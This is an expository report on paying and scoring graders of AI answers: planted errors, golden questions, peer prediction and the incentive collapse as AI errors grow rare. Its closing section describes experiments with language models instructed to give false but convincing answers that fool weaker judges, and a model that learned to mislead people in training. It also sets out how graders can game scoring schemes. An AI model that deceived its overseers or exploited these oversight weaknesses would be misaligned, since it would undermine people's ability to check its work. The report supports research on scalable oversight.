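The replication project's results took about a year. Liu, Gordon and colleagues expected the wait to discourage forecasters, so they awarded monthly prizes based on surrogate scores, which used other people's forecasts in place of the missing results. They report that participation rose after the prizes began, but they had no comparison group. They also acknowledge that without the results they couldn't say much about whether the scores had identified the best forecasters.

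Delay weakens a human rater's incentive because the reward comes long after the effort. If a rater values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, an effort incentive of 0.16 that arrives in a year is worth 0.128 today. A quick reference with random error rates of 20% and 10% gives an incentive of 0.112 after correction, so for this rater the designer would do slightly better to wait a year for a perfect answer. The quick reference would be better for a rater who expects to leave within months.

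Delay disrupts a model's training but doesn't discourage the model. In the GRPO recipe that Cai and colleagues use, the model writes a batch of answers, and the training program uses the rewards for those answers to adjust the model before the next batch. If reference verdicts arrive a month late, the designer can halt training until then or train on reports by an earlier version of the grader, which become a poorer guide as the grader changes. Estimates of error rates can also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the review rates and judge accuracy in their protocol can drift as the solver and auditor adapt to each other.

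The other option is to train on a quick substitute for the slow answer. Training can then continue without waiting, but the substitute may share the grader's mistakes. If it favors persuasive but wrong arguments, training will teach the grader to accept them long before the true answers arrive.

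## Rare errors and planted errors

Training on a grader's verdicts is meant to make flawed answers rarer, but having fewer flaws to find also makes checking less rewarding. Suppose the model in the running example improves until only 1% of its answers are flawed, while a careful check is still right 90% of the time. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are flawed, and the check flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound answers. So 90 of the 1,080 flagged answers, or 8.3%, are flawed.

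A grader who earns a flat fee for each correct verdict should ignore that alarm. The answer is still 91.7% likely to be sound, so "sound" is the best verdict whatever the check finds. Passing every answer unread is right 99% of the time, while following the check is right only 90% of the time. The fee therefore gives the grader no incentive to check, and multiplying it by a thousand would not change that. With this check, the same is true whenever the base error rate is 10% or lower, because the check itself is wrong 10% of the time.

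| Base error rate | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Incentive, flat fee | Incentive, quadratic rule | Incentive, V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.2% | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 0 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |

The V-shaped rule, with its kink at the base error rate, gives the largest incentive possible under a payment cap of 1. For a check that costs a rater 5 cents, the cap it needs rises from about 31 cents at a 20% error rate to $6.25 at 1%. The quadratic rule would need a cap of about $77 at 1%, because its incentive shrinks roughly with the square of the error rate.

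The flat fee's failure doesn't always matter. If the designer only wants as many correct verdicts as possible, a 90% accurate check on answers that are 99% sound has no value, because rejecting every flagged answer would discard 11 sound answers for each flawed one. The check is useful if the designer considers accepting a flawed answer more than 11 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, or sends flagged answers for further review. A second independent alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 45%, and a third to 88%.

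### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their work for managers, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then do best to limit its use of AI, to go without oversight and accept occasional failures, or to choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers alert. This can be true even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

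The summary recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the running example supports this. Suppose 1% of answers are flawed, and all the flaws are in a recognisable 5% of the answers. A fifth of the answers in that group are then flawed, so even the flat fee gives an incentive of 0.10 to check them, and the grader can safely pass the rest. If the flaws are instead spread evenly, the flat fee gives no incentive to check anything.

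Some evidence suggests that people relax when the AI seems good. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged résumés with help from an AI. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right 75% of the time stayed more alert.

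Both results fit the paradox, but neither shows that pay was the reason. People may relax simply because they trust the AI. The fact-checkers also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. A grader who was only trying to save effort would have no reason to underweight the predictions.

### How fast accuracy pay has to rise

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn the paradox into two theorems. In their model, an AI proposes an output, and a person reviews it and can correct it. The AI is wrong with probability p, which is the base error rate. The person chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost of c(e), and finds and corrects an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore right with probability

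1 − p(1 − q(e))

Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. If the designer pays a fee R for each correct output, extra effort raises the expected payment at the rate R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort improves the chance of catching an error. The person stops adding effort when this rate no longer exceeds c′(e), the rate at which the cost of effort rises. If p halves, the designer has to double R to keep effort at the same level.

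Yin and colleagues illustrate the model with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. A person who exerts an effort of 0.8 then catches 80% of errors, at a cost of 0.32. The fee needed to motivate this effort is 0.8/p per correct output, where p is the AI's error rate. That is 4 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 800 at 0.1%. Nearly all of this money pays for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

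The first theorem applies to a person who cares only about average pay. Under any payment that is linear in the number of correct outputs, the expected payment per item must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the designer wants. Checking only a random sample doesn't change this bound.

The second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which outputs are correct and never falls when one more output is correct. Yin and colleagues count bonuses for overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other reviewers among these payments. The lower bound on expected pay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, again for someone who cares only about average pay. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles this bound, whereas it multiplies the linear bound by a hundred.

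The proof requires a single payment rule that works at every error rate. A designer who knows the error rate can choose a rule to suit it and do far better than linear pay, while still rewarding only accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the designer pays one bonus for a batch of 100 outputs if all of them are right. In Yin and colleagues' illustration, a bonus of about 98 makes an effort of 0.8 the best choice. The person earns the bonus 82% of the time, so the average payment for the whole batch is 80, equal to the flat fee for a single output.

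This calculation is original to this report. The bonus has drawbacks, since the designer needs a reference verdict on all 100 outputs. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the batch must grow to 1,000 outputs to keep the cost per item the same. With a fixed batch size, the cost still grows as 1/p.

The theorems are too optimistic in another respect for a grader who gives yes/no verdicts. Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. In the running example, the check wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, so when only 1% of answers are wrong, it can't improve accuracy, and neither a flat fee nor a batch bonus will motivate the grader to check.

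### Paying more for a catch

Accuracy-only pay is the same for a correct approval as for a correct rejection. The V-shaped rule pays more for whichever is rarer, so neither theorem applies to it. An original calculation based on the running example shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose a careful check costs the grader an amount c. The smallest V-shaped payments that make checking worthwhile are c/(0.8p) for a correct "flawed" and c/(0.8(1 − p)) for a correct "sound". A careful grader earns the payment for "flawed" on a share 0.9p of all items and the payment for "sound" on a share 0.9(1 − p). The average payment per item is

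0.9p × c/(0.8p) + 0.9(1 − p) × c/(0.8(1 − p)) = 2.25c

The error rate cancels out. However rare flaws become, the designer pays 2.25 times the cost of checking on average.

The payment for a catch grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of answers that are flawed. If a check costs c, a catch pays 6.25c when 20% of answers are flawed, 125c at 1% and 1,250c at 0.1%. For a rater whose check costs 5 cents, a catch at the 1% error rate pays $6.25 and a correct approval pays about 6 cents. A careful rater who judges 100 items a week catches nothing in 40% of weeks, and earns about twice as much in a week with one catch as in a week with none. At 0.1%, a catch pays $62.50, but the rater catches an error in only about 9% of weeks.

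The average stays at 2.25c only for a grader who is indifferent to risk. Yin and colleagues assume that a payment's value to the grader rises with its square root, and that the grader values the payment on each item separately. In their illustration, paying only for corrected errors then requires an average of 51 per item at a 1% error rate and 512 at 0.1%, so the incentive collapse returns for such a grader. It also returns if the designer caps payments at a fixed amount, because a catch can then never pay enough.

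Paying a fixed fee for every approval and reviewing only the flagged answers works better when errors are rare. With a cap of 1 and an error rate of 1%, a fee of 0.01 gives an incentive of 0.0079, almost the full 0.008, and the designer reviews only 10.8% of the answers.

### How planted errors restore the incentive

When real errors are rare, planted errors give checkers more to catch without letting more real errors through. Airport security has used this idea in baggage screening, where threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Its main purpose is to train and monitor screeners, but a designer can also attach a reward to each planted error.

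In the scheme that Yin and colleagues propose, the designer makes each item a planted error with probability ρ, independently of the others. On those items, the AI assistant deliberately gives a wrong output, and the person earns a bonus b for correcting it. The person knows ρ and b but can't tell which items are planted. The best effort level then satisfies

ρ μ(b) q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the increase in expected reward from a little more effort. It is the product of the chance that the item is planted, ρ, the value of the bonus to the person, μ(b), and the rate at which effort improves the chance of catching an error, q′(e). The right side is the rate at which the cost of effort rises. The AI's own error rate, p, doesn't appear, so the incentive doesn't weaken as the AI improves.

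Ordinary golden questions don't have this advantage, because if the designer picks them at random from the AI's outputs, only 1% of them are flawed too, and approving everything still earns nearly full pay.

The table compares three ways to pay a risk-neutral person for an effort of 0.8 in Yin and colleagues' illustration. Each cell gives the single payment, then the average payment per item. The planted errors make up 5% of items.

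| AI's error rate | Fee for each correct output | Payment for each real error corrected | Bonus for each planted error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4, average 3.84 | 4, average 0.64 | 16, average 0.64 |
| 1% | 80, average 79.84 | 80, average 0.64 | 16, average 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 800, average 799.84 | 800, average 0.64 | 16, average 0.64 |

Planted errors therefore don't lower the average payment compared with paying for real catches. With the square-root grader, the average payment for planted errors is about 10 at any error rate. Planted errors do keep the single payment smaller, unless real errors are more common than planted ones, as in the first row. A smaller single payment matters if the designer has a payment cap or the grader dislikes risk. The designer also doesn't have to verify real catches, because the correct output for a planted error is already known.

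More planted errors strengthen the incentive but leave fewer real items in the same amount of work. Yin and colleagues work out the best share for a company that uses the labels to estimate an average. If planting costs almost nothing, the best share in their illustration is

ρ = [−w₀ + √(w₀(w₀ + b μ(b)))] ÷ [b μ(b)]

where w₀ is the base pay per item. With base pay of 1 and a bonus of 16, the company should plant errors in 5.9% of items, which produces an effort of 0.94. With a bonus of only 4, it should plant them in 19.5% of items and will get an effort of 0.78.

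### Making errors that pass for real ones

There are two main ways to make planted errors. One is to alter an AI output, for example by moving the box that the AI drew around an object in a photograph. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the changes have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. The other is to reuse past AI mistakes that someone has already corrected, which have no artificial pattern for the grader to recognise.

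Old errors are scarce when the AI is good. If it is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 10,000 reviewed outputs yield about 80 known errors. The collection also lacks any flaw persuasive enough to get past every reviewer, so graders get no practice at finding such flaws and no reward for trying. A designer who knows how to write persuasive flaws can fill this gap by adding them to outputs.

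A designer who can't control the AI's output can instead add tasks that the AI is known to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this less satisfactory because it may change the mix of tasks.

Planted errors can be useful without exactly matching real ones. Yin and colleagues point out that finding a mistake in a text usually takes a proofreader much more work than correcting it. A planted mistake that is unusually easy to correct still rewards careful reading, as long as it is as hard to find as a real one. For numerical answers, the size of the change matters, because a careful grader may reasonably accept a tiny change, while a very large one is obvious without any checking.

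If graders can partly recognise planted errors, the incentive to check carefully weakens. On an ordinary item, ρ in the effort condition becomes the grader's own estimate of the chance that the item is planted. If that estimate is 20% lower than the true rate, effort in the illustration falls from 0.8 to 0.64. As with golden questions, the incentive disappears only if graders can spot every planted error.

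Planted errors also influence what graders look for. If every planted error in a set of proofs is a wrong calculation, graders will learn to recheck the arithmetic and may overlook a missing assumption.

Planted errors do avoid the mistakes that other reference verdicts can share with the grader, because the designer who inserted a flaw knows it is there without having to find it. A grader who falls for persuasive writing will miss the flaw and lose the bonus. The designer still has to check that the change is an error, since a program may still work correctly after one line is altered.

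### Yes/no verdicts need sound items too

Yin and colleagues' bonus assumes that the grader has to supply the correct output. A grader who only says "flawed" or "sound" can collect every bonus without checking anything, by calling every item "flawed". Suppose 5% of items are planted errors and each one caught pays 1. Flagging everything then earns 0.05 per item on average, while a careful grader who catches 90% of the planted errors earns 0.045.

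The same problem affects corrections when there are only two possible labels, because a person who reverses every label the AI proposes will correct all the planted errors. Yin and colleagues' simulations include two-label tasks, but the simulated workers never change a correct label.

The designer can prevent this by also including items known to be sound and paying for correct verdicts on both kinds. If 5% of items are planted errors and another 5% are known to be sound, a grader who passes everything or flags everything earns 0.05. A careful grader earns 0.09, so the effort incentive is 0.04. This is five times the maximum of 0.008 when the designer relies only on natural flaws, which occur in 1% of items, even with a reference verdict on every item. If each check costs the rater 5 cents, the payment cap falls from $6.25 to $1.25, while average pay stays at about 11 cents per item.

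Obvious planted errors reduce this incentive quickly. If a grader can recognise half of the planted errors at a glance, the grader earns the same score on those with or without checking, and the effort incentive falls from 0.04 to 0.0175.

Items known to be sound may be harder to obtain than items with planted errors. The designer can plant an error in a proof by changing one step, but has to verify every step to know that a proof is sound. An earlier review does not guarantee that a proof is sound, since the reviewer may have missed an error. When no expert can judge the work reliably, the designer may be able to add flaws but have few items that are certainly free of them.

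### Correcting the reported probabilities

Planted errors change what a grader's report means. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest grader reports the chance of a flaw among the items that count towards its reward. If those items are the planted errors and an equal number of items known to be sound, the grader starts from a base error rate of 50%. After an alarm, it reports a 90% chance of a flaw, although an ordinary item with the same alarm has an 8.3% chance of being flawed.

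A designer can convert the report using odds, which are the probability of a flaw divided by the probability that there is none. If p is the error rate among ordinary items and p* is the error rate among the items that count, then

corrected odds = reported odds × [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [p*/(1 − p*)]

In the example, a report of 90% means odds of 9. Half the scored items are flawed, so p*/(1 − p*) is 1. Since p is 1%, p/(1 − p) is 1/99. The corrected odds are 9/99, or about 0.091, which gives the right probability of 8.3%. After a check with no alarm, the grader reports 10%, and the same correction gives 0.11%.

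The correction works because evidence multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor whatever the base error rate. An alarm is nine times as likely on a flawed answer as on a sound one, so it multiplies those odds by nine. The correction is valid only if an alarm is as likely on a planted error as on a natural one, and as likely on a known-sound item as on other sound answers. If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the corrected reports will overstate the probability that an ordinary answer is flawed when it raises an alarm.

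The designer also has to know which error rate the grader is assuming. Suppose 5% of items are planted errors, the remaining ordinary items have a 1% error rate, and the designer scores every item. The overall error rate is then 5.95%, and an honest grader who gets an alarm reports 36%. The correction again gives 8.3% if the designer uses 5.95% for p*, but less than 1% if the designer wrongly uses 50%. A human rater may assume neither rate, and even an AI reviewer told the error rate may not use it correctly.

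Plain verdicts contain too little information for this correction. A grader rewarded equally for planted errors and known-sound items should say "flawed" after every alarm, which flags 10.8% of ordinary answers, most of them sound. The designer should therefore have an answer checked again after a "flawed" verdict rather than reject it.

### Removing the planted errors afterwards

The designer must remove planted errors before using the verdicts. If a grader passes a planted error and it stays in the data, the developer may train a model on a deliberate mistake. The original answer still needs a verdict, because the grader saw only the altered version.

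Estimates made from the labels also need adjusting. Yin and colleagues drop the planted items and divide the contribution of each remaining correction by 1 − ρ. With 5% planted errors, 95 ordinary items represent 100. They also divide by q(e), because graders correct only some of the AI's errors. If graders catch 80% of errors and correct 8, the estimated total is 10.

This second adjustment depends on knowing the catch rate. The designer knows how many errors were planted and can estimate the rate from the share that graders catch. If they catch 80 out of 100, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the estimate will be too high, and the designer will underestimate how many natural errors remain.

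### The simulated savings

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on two existing datasets. They used the first to estimate how many people approved of Biden's and Trump's messages after the 2020 US election, and the second to estimate how strongly a chemical modification of proteins is associated with a flexible structure. In both cases, a model supplied predictions and the method chose which items to send to human labellers. Combining planted errors with this way of choosing items reduced the budget needed for the same precision by about 80% on the survey data and about 70% on the protein data, compared with three other methods.

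These tests were computer simulations with no human participants. The simulated labellers responded to bonuses exactly as in the model, with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and random draws determined which errors they caught. The savings are therefore what planted errors would achieve if labellers behaved this way.

Yin and colleagues also tried less favourable assumptions. In one simulation, labellers made only 25% to 75% of the effort that the designer expected. In another, labellers underestimated by 20% the chance that an ordinary item was planted. The scheme still gave more precise estimates than the other methods for the same budget.

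The paper's budget formula includes the bonuses, but its printed algorithm counts only base pay and the cost of making planted errors. The bonuses set by the algorithm add up to as much as base pay. If the simulations followed the printed algorithm and planting errors cost very little, the real saving on the survey data would be about 60% instead of 80%.

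## Scoring graders against each other when no answer is revealed

A designer without trustworthy reference verdicts can still have several graders judge the same item. Peer prediction rewards each grader based on how its report relates to the others' reports.

The simplest method pays two graders whenever they agree, but this discourages them from reporting anything unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement encourages hiding the bad experience. Graders have the same problem when flaws are rare. If 1% of answers are flawed, a grader whose careful check raises an alarm should expect a second careful grader to get an alarm only 17% of the time, so it does best to report "sound".

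### Forecasting another grader's verdict

Miller and colleagues pay a grader for how well its verdict predicts another grader's verdict:

1. Each grader checks the item and says "flawed" or "sound".
2. The designer picks another grader of the same item, called the reference rater.
3. From the first grader's verdict, the designer calculates the probability that the reference rater said "flawed".
4. A proper scoring rule compares this forecast with what the reference rater actually said.

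In the running example, a single careful grader gets an alarm on 26% of items, and two careful graders both get one on 17%. If one gets an alarm, the other therefore does too with probability 17/26, or 65.4%. If one checks and gets no alarm, the other gets one with probability 9/74, or 12.2%. The table shows the resulting payments under the quadratic rule.

| Grader's verdict | Forecast that the other says "flawed" | Payment if the other says "flawed" | Payment if the other says "sound" |
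|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 65.4% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| "Sound" | 12.2% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

If the reference rater is careful and honest, the grader's honest verdict leads the designer to the forecast the grader believes. Because the rule is proper, no other forecast has a higher expected score. Careful and honest work by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to behave differently. The grader doesn't have to calculate any probabilities but must trust the designer to do so correctly.

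The method can also reward effort. A careful grader earns 0.862 on average, and one who says "sound" without looking earns 0.788, so the effort incentive is 0.074. Miller and colleagues prove that the designer can always multiply the payments by enough to cover the cost of checking. For a check that costs a rater 5 cents, the multiplier here is about 68 cents. The V-shaped rule gives a larger incentive, as it does when the answer is revealed. With its kink at 26% and a careful colleague as the reference, the effort incentive is 0.138, not far below the 0.16 that is possible when the designer knows the truth.

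### What the designer has to know

To calculate the forecasts, the designer needs to know the base error rate, how often a careful check flags a flawed answer, and how often it flags a sound one. The graders have to believe the same figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings and asking graders who might disagree to state their own estimates before they see the item. To set the payments, the designer also needs to know how much effort a check takes.

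It is harder to ensure that graders know nothing else that would help them predict each other. Miller and colleagues discuss an employee who has an opinion about a business plan and also some idea of what the boss will think. If the employee's reward depends on the boss's opinion, no scoring rule can draw out only the employee's own opinion. A grader is in the same position if it finds an error in a confidently written answer but expects the other grader to trust confident writing.

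Miller and colleagues recommend asking raters to report separately on everything that might help predict the next report. That could work for a restaurant's food, decor and service, but a designer is unlikely to think of every feature of an AI model's answer that might influence another grader.

### When everyone says the same thing

A grader's best choice depends on what the others do. If the reference rater says "sound" every time, the other grader does best to say the same, which scores 0.985 on every item. Two graders who always say "flawed" score 0.880 each. In either case, a grader can't gain by starting to check alone, so both patterns are equilibria too. Both also give higher scores than the 0.862 for careful work, even before subtracting the effort of checking.

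Miller and colleagues have a partial answer to this kind of collusion. The designer can fund each grader's payment by charging another grader, so the payments add up to zero and the group can't increase its total. But if all the graders break even whatever they do, they are still better off not making the effort to check.

Users of the news site Slashdot earned points for rating comments, and some gave in to this temptation by entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments. According to Miller and colleagues, the staff called this "vote dumping".

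### Subtracting agreement across different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that graders usually judge many items. Two graders who always say "sound" agree on every shared item, but their verdicts also match across completely unrelated items. Careful graders agree much more often on the same item than on different ones. The scheme pays for this difference:

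1. Give the grader 1 point if its verdict on a shared item matches the reference rater's.
2. Take another item that only the grader judged, and one that only the reference rater judged.
3. Subtract 1 point if the verdicts on these two unrelated items match.

In the running example, two careful graders agree on a shared item with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On unrelated items, their verdicts match with probability 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615. Each grader earns the difference, which averages 0.205 per item. Two graders who always say "sound" earn 1 − 1 = 0. A grader who picks verdicts at random also averages zero, even if they say "flawed" as often as a careful grader does.

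Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful and honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any grader a higher reward. This holds even if graders differ in ability or treat some items differently from others. The designer can calculate the reward without knowing the base error rate or anyone's accuracy, although both help in deciding how large to make it. Rewards can be as low as −1, so the designer has to add 1 and halve the result to keep them between 0 and 1, which leaves an effort incentive of 0.102.

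The incentive still shrinks when errors are rare. For a base error rate q and a check that is right with probability a, the expected reward for two careful graders is

2(2a − 1)² × q(1 − q)

which falls from 0.205 to 0.013 if only 1% of answers are flawed. The incentive also depends on the reference rater. If the reference rater's verdicts have nothing to do with the item, a careful grader earns zero on average, just like an idle one.

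### When graders follow the same cheap signal

The proof by Dasgupta and Ghosh assumes that a grader who makes no effort can do no better than flip a coin. In practice, a grader who hasn't properly checked an answer can still see how long it is or how confident it sounds, and so can other graders.

Suppose two graders say "flawed" whenever an answer is short, 26% of answers are short, and length has nothing to do with quality. The graders agree on every shared item, while their verdicts on unrelated items match 61.5% of the time. Without reading anything, each earns 1 − 0.615 = 0.385 per item, almost twice as much as a careful grader. If one of them starts checking carefully, its average reward falls to zero because the other's verdicts still depend only on length.

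| What both graders do | Average reward, quadratic score of forecasts | Average reward, agreement minus agreement across items |
|---|---|---|
| Check carefully and report honestly | 0.862 | 0.205 |
| Always say "sound" | 0.985 | 0 |
| Always say "flawed" | 0.880 | 0 |
| Follow the same cheap signal | 0.958 | 0.385 |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that the problem extends beyond this formula. Their result covers every scheme that calculates rewards from reports alone, works for any group of three or more graders and requires no knowledge of how graders' findings are related. For each such scheme, there are situations in which all graders would prefer the outcome where everyone follows a signal that takes little effort to get.

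The proof considers a signal that takes little effort to use but produces reports with exactly the same statistical pattern as careful checks. Because the reward depends only on the reports, graders who use this signal earn the same reward as careful graders with less effort. When the patterns differ, careful checking may be the better choice, but only if its reports happen to have the pattern that earns more, by enough to cover the extra effort.

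This theorem doesn't cover the method of Miller and colleagues, because that method requires the designer to know the pattern in advance. As the table shows, that knowledge doesn't prevent the problem in the running example. A statistical test could catch two graders who agree 100% of the time when careful graders should agree 82% of the time. Graders who relied on a low-effort signal but read it slightly differently would be harder to catch.

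### Why peer prediction can weaken spot checks

A designer who can get reference verdicts for a few items might spot-check those items and use peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare how many spot checks this hybrid needs with how many a simpler scheme needs if it pays a fixed amount for every unchecked item.

In the running example, suppose a grader needs at least 0.02 in pay to make a check worth the effort. The designer scores spot-checked items with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, using a trusted grader who is right 90% of the time as the reference. On these items, a careful grader earns 0.205 on average, and one who follows the low-effort signal earns zero. If pay for the other items is fixed, careful work is each grader's best choice, whatever the other graders do, once the designer spot-checks about 10% of items, because 10% of 0.205 is just over 0.02.

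If the designer uses peer prediction for the remaining 90%, graders who all follow the low-effort signal earn 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.346 per item. Graders who all check carefully earn only 0.185 after subtracting the effort. Careful checking earns more only if the designer spot-checks at least 52% of items. The spot checks have to outweigh the peer rewards on unchecked items, which encourage graders to keep agreeing on the low-effort signal.

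Gao and colleagues prove that fixed pay never needs more spot checks than the hybrid if one condition holds. The condition is that, with no spot checks and no effort needed to check, graders could settle on reporting the low-effort signal and would earn more that way than by checking carefully. They show that every scheme they knew of that fit their definition meets this condition under mild assumptions. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks by the designer as too wasteful at the scale needed.

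The importance of the result depends on whether graders would actually settle on a signal that takes little effort to observe. If they all expected one another to check carefully, peer prediction would give them a reason to do so without any spot checks. Gao and colleagues also require that careful work be the outcome graders like best. They note that people reported honestly in some experiments but colluded on uninformative reports in another. They also assume that rewards cost nothing to give, which suits course marks better than wages.

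### Trusted graders at the top

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is even a small chance that a trusted grader judges an item, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. But a small chance gives only a small incentive. If 5% of reference raters are trusted and the rest always say "sound", checking adds only 0.010 to a grader's expected reward, so the designer would have to make the payments much larger. If the rest instead follow a signal that takes little effort to read and that the grader can also see, and the effort of a check is equivalent to losing 0.02 of reward, about 69% of reference raters have to be careful before checking is the grader's best choice.

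Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a way to reward many graders using only a few trusted verdicts. As Gao and colleagues describe it, graders form a tree. Staff verdicts determine the rewards of the top layer, whose verdicts then serve as the reference for the layer below, and so on. The graders at the top have a reason to be careful, so those below them do too. If each grader serves as the reference for ten others, a top layer of ten can support 1,110 graders in three layers, and staff check only the top ten.

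The scheme requires every grader to know its layer and to trust the layers above. If more than about 31% of the graders in one layer follow a low-effort signal, those in the layer below do better by following it too, and the carelessness spreads to lower layers. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* describes a similar scheme that Goel and Faltings proposed in 2019, in which golden questions motivate a small group of graders, whose reports help to motivate the rest. Surrogate scoring, which corrects for a reference's known error rates, is another option if the graders' mistakes are independent.

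### Peer grading with test papers

Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading*, use trusted verdicts to solve a different problem, which is that students may mark others down to improve their own rank. In their survey at an Indian technical institute, 49% of 549 respondents expected fellow students to do this. Their mechanism, Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance (PEQA), has five stages:

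1. Teaching staff grade a small number of papers, called probes.
2. Each student grades several papers, half of which are probes, without knowing which ones.
3. The mechanism estimates each student's bias, which is the average difference from the staff marks, and reliability, which is higher when those differences vary less.
4. It subtracts the bias from the student's other marks and combines the marks for each paper, giving more weight to reliable graders.
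5. Students receive marks for the quality of their grading and can ask staff to regrade their own papers.

Suppose three probes deserve 60, 70 and 80 points and a student gives them 54, 66 and 75. The student is 5 points too harsh on average, so the mechanism turns a mark of 65 on another paper into 70. Marking everyone down by the same amount therefore achieves nothing. A student who gives every paper 70 points without reading it would look unreliable, because the error would differ from probe to probe.

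Chakraborty and colleagues tried PEQA on a weekly quiz in a computing course. Only 1 of 41 final scores was wrong, and PEQA was significantly more accurate than a session that used the median of the students' marks, which Chakraborty and colleagues call the most popular method in large online courses. Students were as biased and as reliable on probes as on other papers, which suggests that they couldn't tell which papers were probes. These results come from one course and don't show that PEQA made students grade more carefully, because removing bias and giving less weight to erratic graders can improve the final scores even if nobody works harder.

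PEQA depends on staff grading the probes correctly, so it is closer to golden questions than to peer prediction. It also relies on numerical marks, because if graders can only say "flawed" or "sound", there is no constant amount to subtract from a harsh verdict.

### Expressing peer prediction as a rate of spot checks

Peer-prediction schemes reward graders on different scales, which makes the schemes hard to compare with each other or with spot checks. In 2024, Xu and colleagues proposed a common measure, spot-check equivalence, which expresses a scheme's strength as the rate of spot checks that would work equally well.

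The effort incentive is a rough version of this measure. It is 0.16 when the designer checks every item against the truth. If all the other graders are careful, the forecasting method with a V-shaped rule gives 0.138, the same as spot-checking 86% of items, and the rescaled formula of Dasgupta and Ghosh gives 0.102, the same as spot-checking 64%.

If the other graders always say "sound", both figures fall to zero or below. If they follow a signal that takes little effort to read, a grader loses by switching to careful work. Any report of a single percentage should therefore state what the other graders are doing.

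### Using peer prediction on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of language models. Where Miller and colleagues needed a designer who knew the relevant probabilities, they use another language model to estimate them. Each round has three roles:

- The source is the model whose answer gets the score.
- The target is another model that answered the same question.
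- The expert is a model, possibly a very weak one, that estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer.

The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

averaged over all targets and experts. If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source gains ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the source loses about 0.69. In both cases the expert first sees the target's answers to three other questions, so the source should get little credit for merely sharing the target's usual style. This resembles the subtraction in the formula of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

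Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, taken from collections such as MATH and MMLU. They asked for free-form answers and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The models ranged from SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. Larger Llama models tended to score higher.

One experiment compared honest copies of a model with copies instructed to give false but convincing answers. Ordinary judging, in which a model rates each answer from 1 to 10, was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction generally distinguished honest from deceptive models better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

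Qiu and colleagues explain this by analogy with a juror hearing an informant's testimony. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the testimony makes little difference. A weak juror depends heavily on it, so honest testimony helps a lot and dishonest testimony does a lot of damage. The same trend appeared when the participants came from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

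The pattern is less regular for individual pairs of models. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on only 44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores of individual answers correlated with whether the answers were correct:

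| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

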